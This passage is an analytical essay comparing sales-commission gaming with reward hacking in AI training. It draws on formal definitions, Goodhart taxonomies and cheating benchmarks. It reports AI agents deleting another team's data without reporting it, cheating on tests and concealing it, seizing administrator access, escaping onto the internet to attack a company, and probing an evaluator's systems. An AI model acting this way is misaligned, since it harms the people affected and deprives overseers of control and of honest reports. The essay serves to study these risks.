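The vendor corresponds to an AI developer, the salesperson to the system the developer trains, and the commission to the reward, which in reinforcement learning is the score a training program gives the system's behavior. The program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The price concession corresponds to whatever harm the score doesn't count.

The AI safety company Gray Swan tests whether AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Free space was the proxy, as quarterly revenue was at the vendor Larkin studied, and the harm fell on the other team.

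The case differs from many cases of reward gaming by AI systems, in which the score doesn't register the harm at all. Here the vendor's records showed every discount, and a discount lowered the salesperson's commission, though not by enough to prevent the gaming.

### Commission as a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

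J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is what the principal wants, switching from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

The airline and bank deals meet this definition. Let π be leaving both deals as they are, and π′ be bringing the bank's deal forward with a 15% discount. Under the whole-quarter rule, switching from π to π′ raises the commission by $28,800 and lowers the firm's revenue, net of commission, by $118,800. Under the vendor's disguised table, which uses brackets, the switch would raise the commission by $22,200 and lower the firm's net revenue by $112,200.

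But a flat commission is hackable too. Suppose a salesperson on a flat 5% wins a $100,000 sale by promising custom work that costs the firm $150,000. Compared with declining the sale, the salesperson earns $5,000 more and the firm loses $55,000. The definition requires only one such pair of policies, and one nearly always exists. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that involve chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

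Their example of a cleaning robot helps to show why. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner, who rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is safe, because no choice that scores higher is worth less to the owner. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean rooms only some of the time. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time scores less, at 0.4, but is worth more, at 1.4.

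Asking which policies an agent can choose is more useful than calling its pay scheme hackable. Larkin's salespeople could move deals between quarters, while Kuhn and Yu's menswear teams could hardly change when a sale took place. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent has a finite set of policies, so limiting an agent's options can make an imperfect proxy safe.

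### A cobra effect

Goodhart's law covers several different problems, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four kinds:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. A vendor that promotes its top sellers will promote some people who just had good territories.
- **Extremal:** the link between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values. A record quarter may mostly be a sign that someone moved deals into it.
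- **Causal:** the principal's own intervention breaks the link, for example if a manager books next quarter's sales early.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals breaks the link.

Larkin's case is adversarial and best fits a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred them in response. In this subtype, the principal uses an incentive to make the agent care about a measure as well as its original goal. The agent then looks for something that affects the measure and that the principal left out or treated as fixed. At the vendor, this was the signing date. Quarterly sales are supposed to measure how much a salesperson sold, but they also depend on when the customers signed.

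It is harder to say where AI systems belong. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that it depends on agents while the other kinds are mostly statistical. That matters here because a system in training may have no goals of its own at first. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early system that was supposed to grab a ball with a digital claw but learned to hover the claw in front of the ball, which fooled the human observer. Training had reinforced a trick that the system found more or less by accident. A current model that searches for an answer key is much more like the cobra breeders.

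### Neglected work and moved deals

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. In their model, the quality of a system's work has many dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity, but the developer's evaluation covers only some of them. The developer values a dimension at w and the evaluation rewards it at r. The system divides a fixed amount of effort as if the dimensions had these weights:

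measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

Here λ is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the system's behavior. Suppose the developer values two dimensions at 1 each, and the evaluation rewards only the first, also at 1. If λ is 0.5, the system gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension, whereas the developer would want an even split.

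Wang and Huang argue that this gets worse as systems gain more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 40 tools give 820. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 200 of the 820. This assumes that each interaction needs its own check, but one good test of the finished work might cover many of them.

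The multi-task result concerns how agents divide effort among tasks, not when they report results. It fits the drug company's salespeople, who neglected doctors because only pharmacy orders earned commission, better than it fits Larkin's, since moving a deal takes little effort away from other work. A flat rate removes the incentive to move deals, but it doesn't stop salespeople from neglecting work that earns no commission.

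The closest thing to an accelerating commission in AI training may be a score with a threshold. If a coding system scores 1 when its program passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise, a system stuck on nine has a lot to gain by cheating on the tenth. Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when stuck, and that some cheat only on harder versions of a task. But hard tasks leave fewer honest ways to score well under any scoring rule. Training also usually scores each task separately, so a system can't hold back a success for later as a salesperson can.

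### How often AI systems cheat

Recent tests have found large differences in how much AI models cheat. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents difficult tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Averaged over ten categories of task, Grok 4.7 had the highest cheating score, at 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 11.2%.

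Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. Faisal reports a much higher rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also scored about 75% on CheatBench.

These percentages measure how often agents cheat when they have the chance, while Larkin's 6–8% is an estimate of the share of revenue the vendor lost to gaming. The two can't be compared, because how often an agent cheats doesn't determine how much damage it does.

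### Pay and training

Salespeople already want money when they join the vendor, and a commission scheme changes what they have to do to get it. They read the scheme and work out how to earn more, like the veteran who knew that waiting a quarter was worth $20,000 to him.

An AI system isn't paid the way a salesperson is. Training changes the system so that behavior that scored highly becomes more likely. A system can therefore learn to game a reward without having any notion of it. Rogero mentions medical models that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. It would be strange to say that these models intended to cheat, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

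People can also game incentives without intending to. *Unconscious Economics* distinguishes three ways incentives change behavior: people respond to them deliberately, people repeat what has worked without thinking about why, and the people they favor get ahead. One of its examples is a sales office where commission favors the more ruthless staff, who gain influence and then shape the office's policies. At Larkin's vendor, salespeople who happened to discount heavily at the end of a quarter might have earned more and stayed longer, without anyone planning it.

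Trial and error probably explains only a small part of what Larkin found, because each salesperson closed too few deals to learn much that way. Salespeople could have picked up the habit from colleagues, but they also responded less to commission when a gold star was at stake, which looks like deliberate choice. An AI system can make many thousands of attempts in training, so it has far less need to plan.

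However, some AI systems seem to take account of how they will be graded. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 on assumptions about what its users and its grader each wanted. When the users' and grader's wishes conflicted, o3 favored the grader, and did so more as training went on. In a CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, and opened the file in its next step. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

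The difference between pay and training also affects how easily a principal can fix the problem. A firm can change its salespeople's incentives overnight by changing its commission scheme, but an AI developer who corrects a faulty reward still has to retrain the model to change the habits it has already learned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current models' misbehavior mainly to poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check, but leaves open how much of it would remain if developers perfected those incentives.

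Learning to game rewards in training can also lead to other misbehavior. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Nothing suggests that Larkin's salespeople went on to sabotage the vendor, although sales records wouldn't show it.

Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable was a partial remedy. The model was then following instructions when it exploited a flaw, so training didn't reinforce disobedience. If a sales manager told salespeople that gaming the timing of deals was acceptable, they would presumably just do it more.

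### What limited the vendor's loss

The vendor's managers knew about the gaming but kept the scheme because they didn't want to lose their superstar salespeople. AI developers also sometimes continue training after finding a problem. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in July 2026, removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

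The vendor's managers knew that salespeople could change dates and prices, and roughly how much this could cost, but AI developers often don't know how a system will game its reward. When OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, its scoring system turned out to favor answers that mentioned goblins, and several models began mentioning them excessively. This was harmless, but a developer would not have thought to check for it.

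The vendor's own rules, the law and the market also limited its loss. Salespeople needed approval for large discounts, and anyone who invented a customer risked being fired or prosecuted. A vendor that gave away too much would lose ground to its competitors, although competition for top salespeople helped keep the scheme in place.

An AI developer can restrict what a system has access to, much as the vendor restricted discounts. But the system cannot be fired or jailed, so the restrictions have to work without the threat of punishment. In one AISI test that was impossible by mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against weaker security.

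### Whether smarter agents do more harm

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that experience with human agents should make us less worried about AI. His Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals will gradually take control of society's future from people. Hanson accepts that AI agents may fail their principals, but he expects the losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Economists' models of agency usually assume perfectly rational agents and still tend to predict modest losses. He therefore puts the burden of argument on anyone who expects AI to be radically different.

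Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off on average with more capable agents. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took his throne. One case can't refute a claim about averages, but it shows that a capable agent may take power from the person he is supposed to serve.

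The economic models also leave out much of what worries people about AI. They rarely cover agents more intelligent than their principals. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. Modest losses in a model that rules out surprises are weak evidence of how much a principal could lose when an agent does something unforeseen.

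Economists often measure these problems by agency rents, the extra that agents earn because principals can't see everything the agents know and do. These rents can be much smaller than the principal's loss. In the airline and bank example, the firm loses about four times what the salesperson gains, because most of the loss goes to the bank as a discount.

Larkin's case meets most of the models' assumptions. The salespeople were presumably no smarter than their managers, who knew about the gaming and could fire them. The vendor absorbed the loss of 6–8% of its revenue as a cost of doing business, which supports Hanson's view. But that loss came from people who each closed only a few deals a year and used a trick that everyone in the industry knew. An agent with more options and less supervision might cause its principal far greater losses.

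The evidence on whether more capable AI systems cheat more often is mixed. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, because they found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods matter a lot. In Gray Swan's tests, one of the newest models had the lowest cheating rate.

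The evidence that cheating has become more sophisticated is stronger. Early systems exploited bugs in simple simulations, while the models that attacked Hugging Face coordinated a break-in at another company. Even if the rate of cheating stays the same, each case could do more harm as models become more capable.
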